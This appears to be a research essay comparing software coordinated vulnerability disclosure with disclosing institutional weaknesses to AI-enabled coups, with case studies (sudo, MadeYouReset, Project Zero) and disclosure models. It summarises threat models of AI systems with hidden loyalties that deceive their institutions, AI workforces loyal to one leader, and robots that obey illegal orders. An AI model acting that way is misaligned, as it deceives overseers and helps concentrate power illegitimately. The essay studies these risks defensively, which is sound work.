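# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a model for institutional weaknesses to AI-enabled seizures of power

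## What is coordinated disclosure, and what is an institutional weakness to AI?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, for instance to read private files or take over a machine. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (coordinated disclosure for short) is the usual way of handling newly found vulnerabilities. Whoever finds one reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and publishes it after a fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed.

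States, armed forces and companies have flaws too. A law may grant a power that nobody expected anyone to use in full, or a chain of command may leave unclear whose order counts when two conflict. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could make such flaws much easier to exploit, even for an AI-enabled seizure of power, in which a person or small group uses AI to take control of a state or organisation illegitimately. Anyone who notices such a flaw has to decide what to do with the knowledge, who else needs to know what, and when. The same questions recur throughout *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the handbook of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between security researchers and software makers.

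### From report to patch

Sudo is a small program on Linux computers that lets chosen users run commands with an administrator's powers. Mirch (2025), in *Vulnerability advisory*, described a flaw that gave those powers to any user with an account on an affected machine. The advisory ends with a dated log of how he and sudo's maintainer, Todd Miller, handled the flaw.

Mirch, who works for the security firm Stratascale, sent Miller a report on 1 April 2025. Two days later he wrote again to ask whether it had arrived, and Miller answered that day. By 8 April MITRE, the organisation that numbers publicly known vulnerabilities, had given the flaw an identifier. Stratascale had found two flaws in sudo. Miller had a patch for the other one within the week, but this one took him until 9 June, and Mirch asked for news on 23 April, 6 May, 16 May and 4 June. Mirch tested the patch the day after he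 got it and proposed a timetable for going public. On 23 June the patch went to a mailing list for the makers of Linux operating systems, who ship sudo to their own users. Red Hat, one of those makers, opened its own record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32463 sudo* (2025), the next day. On 30 June, ninety days after the first report, Mirch published his advisory, and Miller announced the flaw and the affected versions on a public security list in *CVE-2025-32463* (2025).

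Mirch was the finder in this story. Miller was the fixer, the person with the authority to remove the flaw. The fixer is usually the company that makes the product, called the vendor. The ninety days were the embargo, the period in which those who know of a flaw agree not to publish it.

Nobody needed a coordinator, since one finder could write to one fixer. A coordinator is a third party that passes reports along and helps set the timing, which is useful when a fixer does not answer or when there are many fixers. CERT/CC, for example, contacts the vendor, helps develop and test a patch where necessary, and notifies other firms downstream. It typically plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to make contact. CERT/CC (2000) announced the 45-day rule in October 2000, saying it would publish at that point whether or not a patch existed, barring special circumstances.

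After publication, users remained vulnerable until they installed the new version, and on 3 July a Fedora user was asking Red Hat's developers to package one. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, the US government added the flaw to its list of those under active attack on 29 September, three months after the patch came out. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility* also warned of reported attacks and urged users to update immediately. The exposure window is the time between possible attackers learning of a weakness and someone fixing it, and it was still open on any machine that nobody had updated.

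### Full disclosure, silence, and the word "responsible"

On 1 April, Mirch could have chosen full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw in detail at once, without giving the maker time to fix it. Its supporters argue, according to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, that users learn how bad the problem is and can defend themselves or demand action, and that other researchers can check the finding. But attackers learn of the flaw at the same time. In the sudo case, they would have had ten weeks before a patch existed, and Mirch noted that there was no workaround for users to apply in the meantime.

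He could also have told nobody. Some finders stay silent permanently, hoping attackers will never discover the flaw, and some vendors like this because it spares them bad press. It is hard to say how well silence works because, as CERT/CC points out, the cases are by definition hidden. Partial disclosure is also possible. A vendor may warn only its customers, or a finder may publish a warning but withhold the technical details.

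CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* opposes indefinite silence partly because, without a dependable route to publication, people who discover flaws feel they must go public to force the vendor to act. With a deadline for publication, finders have a reason to wait, and vendors know that waiting will not make the problem disappear. Coordinated disclosure therefore keeps flaws secret only temporarily.

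For years this was commonly called "responsible disclosure", which vendors tended to define as telling only the vendor until it issued a patch. The name implied that a finder who published after a vendor had failed to act on a report for a year was irresponsible. In July 2010 Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) dropped the word "responsible" and described responsibility as shared by finders, vendors and makers of security products. In a companion post, Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris credited the new term to Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation and quoted another researcher, Chris Wysopal, who found "responsible" too loaded.

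The one substantive change was that finder and vendor could now publish before a patch was ready if attacks had already begun, and Moussouris stressed that outsiders could see for themselves whether they had. Otherwise it was mostly a new label, as Microsoft's security chief more or less conceded in Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*. *Responsible Disclosure from a Collaborative Security Perspective* (Kolkman, 2017) still used the old label seven years later. The newer name is the better one to borrow for institutions, because "responsible" casts doubt on the finder's conduct and assumes the fixer's good faith.

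### Weaknesses in institutions

An institutional weakness is a gap in the rules, powers or habits of a state, armed force or company that lets someone take or keep power improperly. The definition includes habits because much of what restrains powerful people is unwritten. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI, contains an example for each kind of institution.

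The constitutional example concerns legal powers that governments already hold but often do not fully use because they lack the staff. This limit is not written into constitutions, and cheap AI labour would remove it. A leader could then enforce existing laws selectively against opponents, or widen surveillance, without passing new laws.

In Forethought's hypothetical example for armed forces, a military rushes to buy AI-controlled robots under pressure from a rival state. The developers train the system to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. As a result, the system will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

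The company in the third example is an AI developer. Forethought observed that in April 2025 no rule required such a company to tell the public what the models it used internally could do. A chief executive might also be able to demand unmonitored access to these models by arguing that monitoring slowed work down or created legal liability. Together, these gaps could leave a few people with far more powerful tools than anyone outside the company knew about.

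The examples reflect three ways that, according to Forethought, advanced AI raises the risk of a coup. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A leader has to win over soldiers and officials and keep their support, but AI systems that replace them could follow one person's instructions. The leaders of an institution have a motive to insist on that, and often the authority.

Another is hidden loyalty. An AI system could appear to serve the institution while working for someone else, most plausibly an executive at the company that built it. That executive could use loyal internal systems to build the same loyalty into each new generation, including one that a military later buys. Testing might not catch this, particularly if the auditors had weaker AI than the company.

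The third danger is exclusive access. If a handful of people control systems that surpass human experts at hacking, weapons design or political strategy, nobody else can check those people's power. Forethought expects access to narrow as the number of leading AI projects falls and fewer people within each have full access. The three dangers also reinforce one another. For example, exclusive access to the best systems makes it easier to plant hidden loyalties that others cannot detect.

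Forethought's case is a fairly careful argument about incentives and capabilities, based largely on invented scenarios rather than past events. Forethought says that all three dangers would require AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. The first two would also require institutions to have deployed such systems widely. Hidden loyalty has some experimental support, because researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, but Forethought describes that deception as basic and easy to discover.

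Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. Forethought calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power", and attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. This safeguard is rarely written into an institution's rules. A badly drafted emergency power can remain in place for decades without being abused because the people needed to carry out the abuse would refuse. If obedient machines replace those people, the same text becomes dangerous.

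That makes institutional weaknesses hard to spot, because someone who reads only the rules will miss the ones that staff have been compensating for. The change may also come before full automation. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* predicts that hacking skills comparable to those of Mythos, a recent AI model, will spread to rival developers and eventually to open models, and that a considerably smaller group will then be able to cause targeted political disruption. This prediction rests on reasoning without measurements, so it deserves modest weight.

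### The analogy and three objections

Some of the reasons for coordinated disclosure in software also apply to institutions. The people who write an institution's rules cannot foresee every use, and a gap can sit unnoticed for years, much as the flaw in sudo had been there since June 2023. An attacker can use knowledge of the gap immediately, but a defender benefits only once it is repaired. Publishing at once therefore helps attackers first, while saying nothing leaves the gap for the next person to find, or for an AI system set to search the law for legal zero-days (previously unknown flaws that cause serious disruption as soon as someone points them out or uses them). Reporting the gap privately, with a deadline, avoids both problems.

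AI makes the two cases more alike, because some of the most important rules will be model specs, documents that describe how an AI system should behave and that developers train it to follow. The missing ranking in the military example is a gap in a model spec, and a developer could close it before anyone deployed a robot. Forethought also argues that many of those who might seize power are probably opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance, so removing the chance early could prevent most attempts. This is a guess about psychology, but if it is right, it favours quiet repair, because advertising an open weakness is worse when the threat is opportunists than when it is a determined enemy who would look for one anyway.

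Against all this stand three objections.

An institution has no vendor who can patch it. Nobody can rewrite a constitution on their own authority, as Miller could rewrite sudo. Some software flaws also have no single party who can fix them. In 2025 three researchers at Tel Aviv University reported MadeYouReset, a way of overloading web servers that affected many separate implementations of HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic. CERT/CC collected responses from dozens of organisations. Fastly had a fix in place by 2 June, while Varnish Software released several of its patches only on 13 August, the day the flaw became public. The working group in charge of the protocol replied that the implementations were at fault, not the protocol.

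Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reported in *MadeYouReset* that their company, Cloudflare, heard of the problem in May and found its systems safe. seanmonstar (2025), who maintains one of the implementations, received the report on 23 May and described in *hyper HTTP/2 (Didn't) MadeYouReset* several months of stressful work, much of it coordination. So disclosure can work even when no single party can make every fix. But each of those organisations could repair its own product without asking the others, whereas one chamber of a parliament usually cannot fix a weakness without the other's agreement.

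Legal fixes take years, whereas the sudo patch took ten weeks and CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation. CERT/CC allows more time when a repair means changing a technical standard, but it warns that leaks become more likely the longer an embargo lasts and the more parties know. A constitutional amendment is close to the worst case, because it takes a long time and involves many people. Legislators also debate in the open, so the bill that closes a gap may be the first public notice that the gap exists.

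The people responsible for fixing an institutional weakness may be the ones who would exploit it. Forethought considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and a private report about a company, a state or an army would normally go to those same people. Kolkman describes disclosure as a social compact between those who find flaws and those who fix them, which presumes that both want the flaws fixed. Bad faith also occurs in software disclosure. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* accepts it as a reason to publish early, and Kolkman notes that governments may hold on to flaws for police work or espionage. But a vendor who ignores a report leaves its users roughly as exposed as they were before. A confidential report on which of a president's powers lack a check could help him seize power, while the embargo keeps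 the information from everyone who might have stopped him.

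## Why does coordinated disclosure work for software?

A vendor that receives a private report of a flaw has good reasons to delay fixing it. Engineers who write the patch cannot work on new features, and a hurried patch may break something else. An attack mostly harms the software's users. The vendor may lose customers and some of its reputation, but it rarely compensates users for stolen files. While the flaw stays secret, even these losses seem unlikely.

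Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor an incentive to patch a flaw before a deadline. Until then, the finder keeps the flaw under embargo, which spares the vendor bad publicity and avoids alerting attackers. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder publishes anyway, and the vendor has to explain to its customers why it hasn't released a patch.

The bargain therefore depends on the threat of full disclosure. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in 2007 that private reporting "remains a good idea only as long as full disclosure is the threat", and he repeated the line in Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*.

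According to Project Zero (2019), researchers on Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to publish before the team adopted deadlines. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. (Project Zero uses the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for that older arrangement, whereas CERT/CC also uses it for reports with a deadline.) Once the team set deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster to reports about the same product, measured over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero names neither vendor, and other things may have changed in those years, so this evidence is only suggestive.

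### How long should the embargo last?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the bargain economically. A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, tells the vendor about a flaw on day 0 and commits to publishing it on day T. The vendor knows T and chooses the day t to release a patch.

Developing the patch costs the vendor C(t), which falls as t gets later, because rushing is expensive. Attacks cost users an expected amount L(t, T), which rises the longer the flaw goes without a patch and falls the longer the details stay secret. The vendor bears only a fraction λ of the users' losses, somewhere between 0 and 1. In slightly simplified notation:

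- The vendor minimises C(t) + λL(t, T).
- The public body wants to minimise C(t) + L(t, T).

The vendor delays its patch as long as another day saves it more in development costs than λ times the extra harm to users, where λ is less than 1. The public body would delay only as long as the saving exceeded all of that harm, so the vendor patches too late.

The public body cannot choose the day the vendor finishes a fix, t, but it can choose the day the flaw is made public, T. Users lose little per day while attackers must find the flaw themselves, and much more once anyone can read about it. The vendor bears part of that loss, so its own losses also jump at T, which gives a vendor that would otherwise have waited longer a reason to finish by then.

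Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra day of delay saves the vendor 90,000 dollars divided by the number of the day, which is 3,000 dollars on day 30 and 1,000 dollars on day 90. Users lose 1,000 dollars a day while the flaw is secret and 10,000 dollars a day when it is public without a patch. The vendor bears a fifth of these losses.

| Deadline | Day of the patch | Days public without a patch | Extra cost to vendor and users together, compared with the best deadline |
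|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 0 | 215,000 dollars |
| Day 180 | 180 | 0 | 28,000 dollars |
| Day 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 45 | 45 | 0 | 17,000 dollars |
| Day 30 | 45 | 15 | 152,000 dollars |
| Day 0 (full disclosure) | 45 | 45 | 422,000 dollars |

With no deadline, the vendor takes well over a year to release a patch. With a deadline between 45 and 450 days, it releases the patch on the day of the deadline. If the deadline is shorter than 45 days, the vendor misses it, because working any faster would cost it more than its share of the damage, and users then spend days with a publicly known flaw and no patch. In the published model, losses build up in a more complicated way, and the best date to publish the flaw is sometimes before the patch is ready.

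The best deadline depends on how well secrecy protects users. If attackers found secret flaws twice as easily, so that users lost 2,000 dollars a day during the embargo, the best deadline in this example would drop from 90 days to 45. If they found them three times as easily, it would still be 45, because this vendor will not patch any faster than that. The public body could get a patch sooner only if the vendor could write patches more cheaply or bore more of its users' losses. If λ were zero, no deadline would have any effect.

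Arora and colleagues also let the vendor choose the quality of its patch, and found that a longer embargo does not always produce a better patch. In another version of the model, some users can protect themselves with a workaround before the patch arrives. The workaround gives the public body more leverage, so it shortens the embargo, but users who cannot apply the workaround may end up worse off.

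The model cannot be used to calculate how many days the deadline should be for a real flaw, because nobody can observe λ directly and the losses from attacks that never happened can only be guessed. But it explains why permanent silence and immediate publication both usually do badly, and why a deadline that suits one vendor may be useless against another.

### Patches and attacks in the data

The model assumes that vendors respond faster once a vulnerability's details are public and that attackers use those details. *Economies of software vulnerability disclosure* (Arora and Telang, 2005) had already described data on both, including records of how vendors responded to reports and of attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that log break-in attempts.

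The main study on patches is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010). They combined data from CERT/CC with data from SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. They estimated that publishing an unpatched flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch, the median wait is 69 days. At 2.5% a day, it is 27 days.

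Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects responded faster than makers of closed-source software. Vendors were slower when someone other than CERT/CC published the flaw. Perhaps they took CERT/CC more seriously, or CERT/CC handled the most important reports.

The result is harder to interpret because finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish. A finder might hold back while a vendor is making slow progress, or go public because a patch is nearly done. Another limitation is that the study measured what vendors did after publication, while the bargain relies mostly on what they do to avoid publication.

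In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypot data to compare attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and public flaws with a patch. On average, flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks. Attacks jumped and then faded after a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, but if the flaw was already public, they fell after the patch and gradually rose again later.

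An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the vendor changed, so releasing a patch also reveals the flaw. An embargo protects users until the patch is released, and afterwards their safety depends on how quickly they install it. The honeypot data are about twenty years old, and honeypots mostly catch people who attack machines indiscriminately, so they would tend to miss a spy with one target in mind.

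### Project Zero's deadlines

Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. If the vendor finishes a patch on day 47, the team still publishes on day 90. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced this rule on 13 November 2026, along with plans to shorten the period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The main reason is that AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo.

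If attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero publishes after seven days. It also publishes early if the vendor asks, or if someone else has already made the details public. It may extend an embargo when publication would cause very widespread harm that a delay would help prevent, and it has done so five times in 12 years. One extension covered Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processor chips, which the team kept confidential for 216 days.

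Project Zero has changed its rule several times. In 2020 it tried publishing at 90 days in every case, much as it does now. Willis (2021) then announced that if a vendor patched in time, the team would withhold the technical details for another 30 days while users installed the update. Silvanovich ended that extra period, arguing that attackers can now reconstruct a flaw from its patch almost at once and that users had a false sense of secrecy. She also ended a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch about to ship, partly because negotiating over each flaw was becoming unmanageable. Ending these negotiations also makes the threat to publish more credible, since vendors gain nothing by asking for more time.

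Since 2025, Project Zero has published the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details at that stage (Willis, 2025). Willis wanted to shorten the delay that occurs when one company's product contains another's. For example, a chip maker may have repaired its driver while the phone makers that use the driver have not yet passed the repair on to customers. With early notice, the phone makers know to ask about the repair, and everyone else can see how long the process takes.

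Willis conceded that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to some vendors whose flaws nobody else could fix. But he thought everyone already knew that complex software has flaws, so announcing another gives attackers little help. The embargo now covers only the details of a flaw, not its existence.

#### How often vendors meet the deadline

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had recorded 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch. By its own count, vendors fixed 95.5% in time, including fixes made during the 14-day grace period after the deadline. Of the 1,927 reports since the grace period began in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The remaining 60 missed both deadlines.

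Many recent fixes took longer than the shorter deadlines allow. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page listed 57 flaws that the team had reported that year and vendors had fixed. Vendors had fixed 54 of them within 90 days, 36 within 60 and only 19 within 30. Another 44 reports were still open but had not reached their deadlines.

Another six had passed their deadline without a repair, and five of those were in Android or in Pixel phones, both Google products. Two of the Pixel flaws dated from 17 March. Three flaws from 2025 in BigWave, a video component in Pixel phones, took about 200 days each to repair, according to Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025*. The prospect of publication apparently does not always prompt a timely repair, even at Google, which employs the people who find the flaws.

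High compliance alone does not prove that the deadline causes it, because vendors might have fixed most of these flaws anyway. The timing of repairs is better evidence. Project Zero lists twelve Windows flaws reported in 2025 that Microsoft fixed, and each repair took between 75 and 103 days. This is roughly the pattern expected from a vendor working to a 90-day deadline, although Microsoft's fixed update schedule may explain part of it. In 2026 the two completed Windows repairs took 8 and 19 days, so at least some of these flaws do not need three months.

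When Silvanovich consulted vendors about faster deadlines, they objected that a very short one could lead them to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe flaws reported by others. Some might also decide that they could never meet it and stop trying, which is close to what happens in the 30-day row of the table above. In response, she chose to shorten deadlines gradually. The researcher Marcus Hutchins is not convinced, and predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that software maintainers would eventually burn out and give up.

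A deadline can also harm users if it passes and the flaw becomes public without a patch. Project Zero has argued that publishing a handful of such flaws barely helps attackers, because its reports typically describe one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another way in. Project Zero bases this argument on experience and gives no attack figures to support it. The argument also depends on the number of unfixed flaws staying small, and Silvanovich accepts that moving to short deadlines overnight could have put users at risk.

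Readers commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) raised a conflict of interest. Google benefits when its team lowers confidence in competitors' products, so the team needs to hold Google to the same standard. The public trackers at least make it possible to check whether it does, and Google's record in them is not especially good.

### Finders who have agreed to keep quiet

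Project Zero can threaten to publish because it hasn't promised anyone that it will stay silent, but many independent finders have made that promise. Companies often run bug bounties, schemes that pay people for reporting flaws, and hire an outside platform to manage them. Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer, criticised the terms of some of these schemes in a 2025 talk at the USENIX Security conference, and Schneier on Security reproduces Albert's summary. Some companies direct reports to a bounty platform and accept them only from finders who agree to confidentiality. The agreement can forbid a finder from ever publishing, which leaves the company with no deadline for repairing the flaw.

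Nir Chako, a researcher at the security firm Pentera, described how this happened to him. He reported a flaw to the maker of a widely used program through its official channel. The company confirmed the flaw and rated its severity 7.5 out of 10. It then told him that by submitting the report he had accepted terms that banned publication indefinitely, and that the ban would have applied however he had submitted it. It gave no date for a fix and declined to give the flaw a public identifier. Chako does not name the company, so nobody can check his account, but the terms he describes would stop him from naming it.

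One reply is that such schemes are a different practice from coordinated disclosure. *Balancing long-term technology evolution with short-term side-effects*, by the security research company SRLabs, distinguishes coordinated disclosure from private disclosure, in which the vendor alone decides whether the public ever learns of the flaw. It puts most bug bounties in the private category. On this view, the finder has sold the right to publish, and anyone who wants to keep that right can decline the money.

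Vendors can also write better terms. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's main bounty scheme has always allowed finders to publish after reasonable notice. Google itself will publish every report submitted from 1 December 2026 that earns $10,000 or more, except some connected with special events or grants. It will wait at least 30 days after the repair before publishing.

The reply shows that private reporting does not have to silence finders. It is less help to someone in Chako's position, who says he had no reporting route without the ban. Google's automatic publication begins only after a repair, so it puts no pressure on a company that never makes one. To press such a company, finders need to keep their own right to publish. Albert wants platforms to prohibit permanent confidentiality terms, and used the talk to explain to finders when such terms are not legally enforceable.

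### Six conditions for the bargain

Coordinated disclosure works well for software when these conditions hold:

1. There is an identifiable fixer. Project Zero sends each report straight to the vendor or open-source project responsible for the repair, usually at an address set up for the purpose. The finder does not have to work out who has the authority to act.

2. The fixer gains by fixing. A vendor has to bear at least some of its users' losses, and the fear of losing customers usually sees to that. The condition fails if the fixer would rather use the flaw, as when a government agency keeps one for spying.

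3. The fixer can finish in weeks or months. SRLabs allows about two weeks for a web application that the vendor runs itself, one to two months for business software, and up to three months for firmware, the software built into devices. A much longer job would need an embargo that is hard to keep.

4. The fixer can prepare the repair in private. Project Zero regards a change to publicly visible source code as equivalent to publishing the flaw, even when the developers do not label it as a security repair. It also refuses by default to share its reports with other affected organisations, having seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

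5. The fix removes the flaw and spreads cheaply. A vendor can send the same patch to millions of machines for very little money. First attempts sometimes fail, and Project Zero has seen patches that were incomplete or that introduced a new flaw, but the vendor can correct these and send out another.

6. The threat of publication moves the fixer. The finder must be free to publish, and the fixer must care if that happens. When a vendor declines to repair a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details without waiting for the deadline, so a refusal buys no extra secrecy. SRLabs once published a flaw in full because the company responsible had threatened to sue instead of fixing it.

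## When does revealing a weakness help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a weakness informs attackers and defenders at the same time. In software, defenders usually gain more because the vendor either has a patch ready or can write one within weeks. Where the six conditions behind that result fail, publication may mostly help attackers. Legal scholars, political scientists and AI researchers have each tried to work out what determines which side gains more.

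### Secrecy and the first attack

Programmers often say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system should be safe even when attackers know how it works. Wartime posters warned that loose lips sink ships. In 2004 the American law professor Peter Swire tried to explain how both could be right. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarises his paper, Swire distinguished four cases based on how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out something they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them what to repair and alerting more of them.

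| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publication changes little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell defenders, and keep it from attackers if possible | Military: keep it secret |

A map of a minefield belongs in the military category of Swire's model, since the enemy would find it very useful and the army would learn little from outsiders' comments on it. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) points out that Swire ranked his factors only as high or low, without numbers. His model sorts clear cases well but cannot settle close ones.

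Swire attributes the difference between software and minefields to how often attackers can try. In an early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) imagined a pit covered with leaves on the path to his house. The first trespasser falls in. One who survives will step around the pit next time and can tell friends where it is, so the pit works far better against a first attack than against later ones. The owner can restore the surprise by digging pits in new places. A hidden camera stays useful for longer, because a trespasser can walk past it many times without learning it is there.

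An attacker can buy a copy of a popular program and try thousands of attacks on it at home, almost for free, so attackers soon discover whatever the maker hoped to hide. An assault on a military base, by contrast, is expensive, and the attacker may not get a second chance.

Secrecy should protect many institutional weaknesses fairly well, because attackers often cannot safely test them by trial and error. The leader of a failed coup can lose his freedom or his life, so he cannot try many variants to see which one works. But officials can test some legal weaknesses with little risk, by stretching a power slightly, waiting to see whether a court objects, and then stretching it further.

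Swire's conclusion also depended on who the defenders are. Publication helps them most when there are many of them, when nobody can warn them without attackers hearing, and when no superior can order them to make a fix. An army has a chain of command and can check who its members are, so it can warn the right people quietly. The defenders of a constitution include judges, legislators, civil servants, journalists and voters, who have no shared private channel and no common superior. That favours publishing a constitution's weaknesses, although the rarity of attacks favours keeping them secret.

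Swire also thought that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for the public, because they face no competitors. An official's wish to keep a weakness quiet is therefore poor evidence that secrecy is safer.

### What terrorists could use

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked when a government should publish information that might help terrorists. Their answer depends on whether the information is general, meaning it could lead someone to a weakness that nobody has noticed yet, or target-specific, meaning it describes a weakness that the government already knows about.

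In the model, terrorists look for targets to attack while the government looks for the same targets to protect them, and publishing general information speeds up both searches. Waiting costs the terrorists money and gives the government time to repair what they might have attacked. If the government searches much faster, the terrorists do best to attack early, choosing from the targets they have already found, which are rarely valuable. If the terrorists search much faster, any release of information makes things worse.

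A study of American border checks shows how publishing a weakness can help defenders. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used public data on fingerprint readers to analyse US-VISIT, a system meant to stop known terrorists from entering the country. They found that people with poor-quality prints were more likely to get through, and that scanning more fingers in those cases would improve the system even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The programme was adopting a version of this change when Shapiro and Siegel wrote. Its managers had never considered that someone might cheat in this way, so they would not have known which outside experts to ask.

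Shapiro and Siegel were confident that society would normally be better than terrorists at finding weaknesses, because it has universities and think tanks while a terrorist group has a few amateurs. That confidence is harder to justify for an AI-enabled seizure of power, because a head of state has government lawyers and an executive at an AI company may have better AI than anyone outside it. Shapiro and Siegel considered it highly unlikely that an attacker would search better than everyone else, but that case resembles the danger of exclusive access that Forethought describes.

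#### When the weakness is already known

For target-specific information the trade-off is easier to write down. Let *k* be the chance that attackers already know of a weakness, and *s* the chance that an attack on it would succeed. In a simplified version of Shapiro and Siegel's argument, secrecy leaves a risk of *k* × *s*. Suppose that publication makes certain that attackers know, but leads to better defences that lower the chance of success to *s′*. The risk is then *s′*, so publication is safer when

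*s′* < *k* × *s*.

If an attack would succeed 80% of the time and there is an even chance that attackers already know of the weakness, publication reduces the risk only if defenders then push the success rate below 40%. If the chance that attackers know is 10%, defenders have to push the success rate below 8%. If defenders can do nothing, *s′* equals *s*, and publication cannot reduce the risk, though it does no harm if attackers already knew.

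Nobody can observe *k*, but Shapiro and Siegel suggested asking whether a passer-by could notice the weakness and whether an internet search turns it up. Anyone can see tank cars of dangerous chemicals on the railway near the US Capitol, so talking about them tells terrorists little. If the swabs used at airports missed a certain kind of explosive, terrorists would need to do a lot of research to find out, so the government would do better to keep quiet.

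Revealing a weakness often helps defenders by putting pressure on an owner who would rather not pay to fix it. Many electrical substations depend on custom-built transformers that take months to replace. Power companies had not kept spares because the transformers rarely fail in normal use. According to Shapiro and Siegel, the industry and the Department of Homeland Security got serious about stockpiling them only after many articles had drawn attention to the problem. This resembles a software vendor patching a flaw because a disclosure deadline is near, although the order of events doesn't prove that the articles caused the change.

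Private warnings are an alternative to public disclosure. Shapiro and Siegel thought they were more workable for a known weakness than for general information, since the government can go straight to the owner. But an owner can ignore a private warning. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the list of threats that power plants had to be able to defeat. It left out some weapons described as a real danger in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought they were too expensive to defend against.

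In another case, Wein and Yifan Liu found a weakness in the milk supply and presented it to government and industry months before publishing. The Department of Health and Human Services still tried to block the article, and failed. Shapiro and Siegel remarked that the objection made sense only if the department knew the industry had not acted on the warning.

Officials also have a personal reason to prefer silence. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 53% said political backlash was "very likely" if they released information about a weakness that someone later attacked. Only 38% of the people they wrote to replied, and all had attended the same training centre, so the figure is rough.

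The analysis treats the government as a single player that wants what is best for society. Shapiro and Siegel acknowledged that this is not true of every official. The simplification is reasonable for terrorism, where the attacker is someone other than the government, but in a seizure of power the person deciding what to publish may be the attacker.

### Factors on each side

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compiled the most detailed list of factors that decide whether disclosure helps defenders or attackers more. They were responding to an argument about GPT-2, a text-generating AI model. In 2019 OpenAI had delayed releasing the full model for fear of misuse and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics drew on that field too. Two master's students rebuilt the model to show that delay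 was futile, and one of them objected that OpenAI was taking several months, when people who find software flaws often wait about one before publishing them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that people on all sides were applying conclusions from a field where flaws are unusually easy to fix.

#### What attackers gain

Publication gives attackers nothing if they would have had the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Attackers might work it out for themselves, hear it from other attackers, or read it in another publication. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the last of these as a justification for publishing, because if each researcher publishes on the grounds that another soon will, everyone publishes. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

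Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. This depends on several things:

- whether they follow the research and understand it;
- whether the publication contains everything they need, or leaves them to supply money, equipment and further skill;
- whether they can turn knowledge meant for defence into a better attack, for example by studying the design of a detector to learn how to evade it.

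These factors imply that attackers of middling ability gain most from disclosure. The most capable would have discovered the weakness without help, and the least capable could not exploit it even with instructions. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on what the researcher publishes. A ready-made tool extends the zone to people with almost no skill, while a discovery that only a handful of scientists could have made extends it to highly capable attackers outside that group.

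This is a deduction, which Shevlane and Dafoe illustrated with sketched curves, not measurements. It is still a good answer to the common argument that publication is harmless because foreign spies surely know about the weakness already. They may well know, but most potential attackers are less capable.

#### What defenders gain

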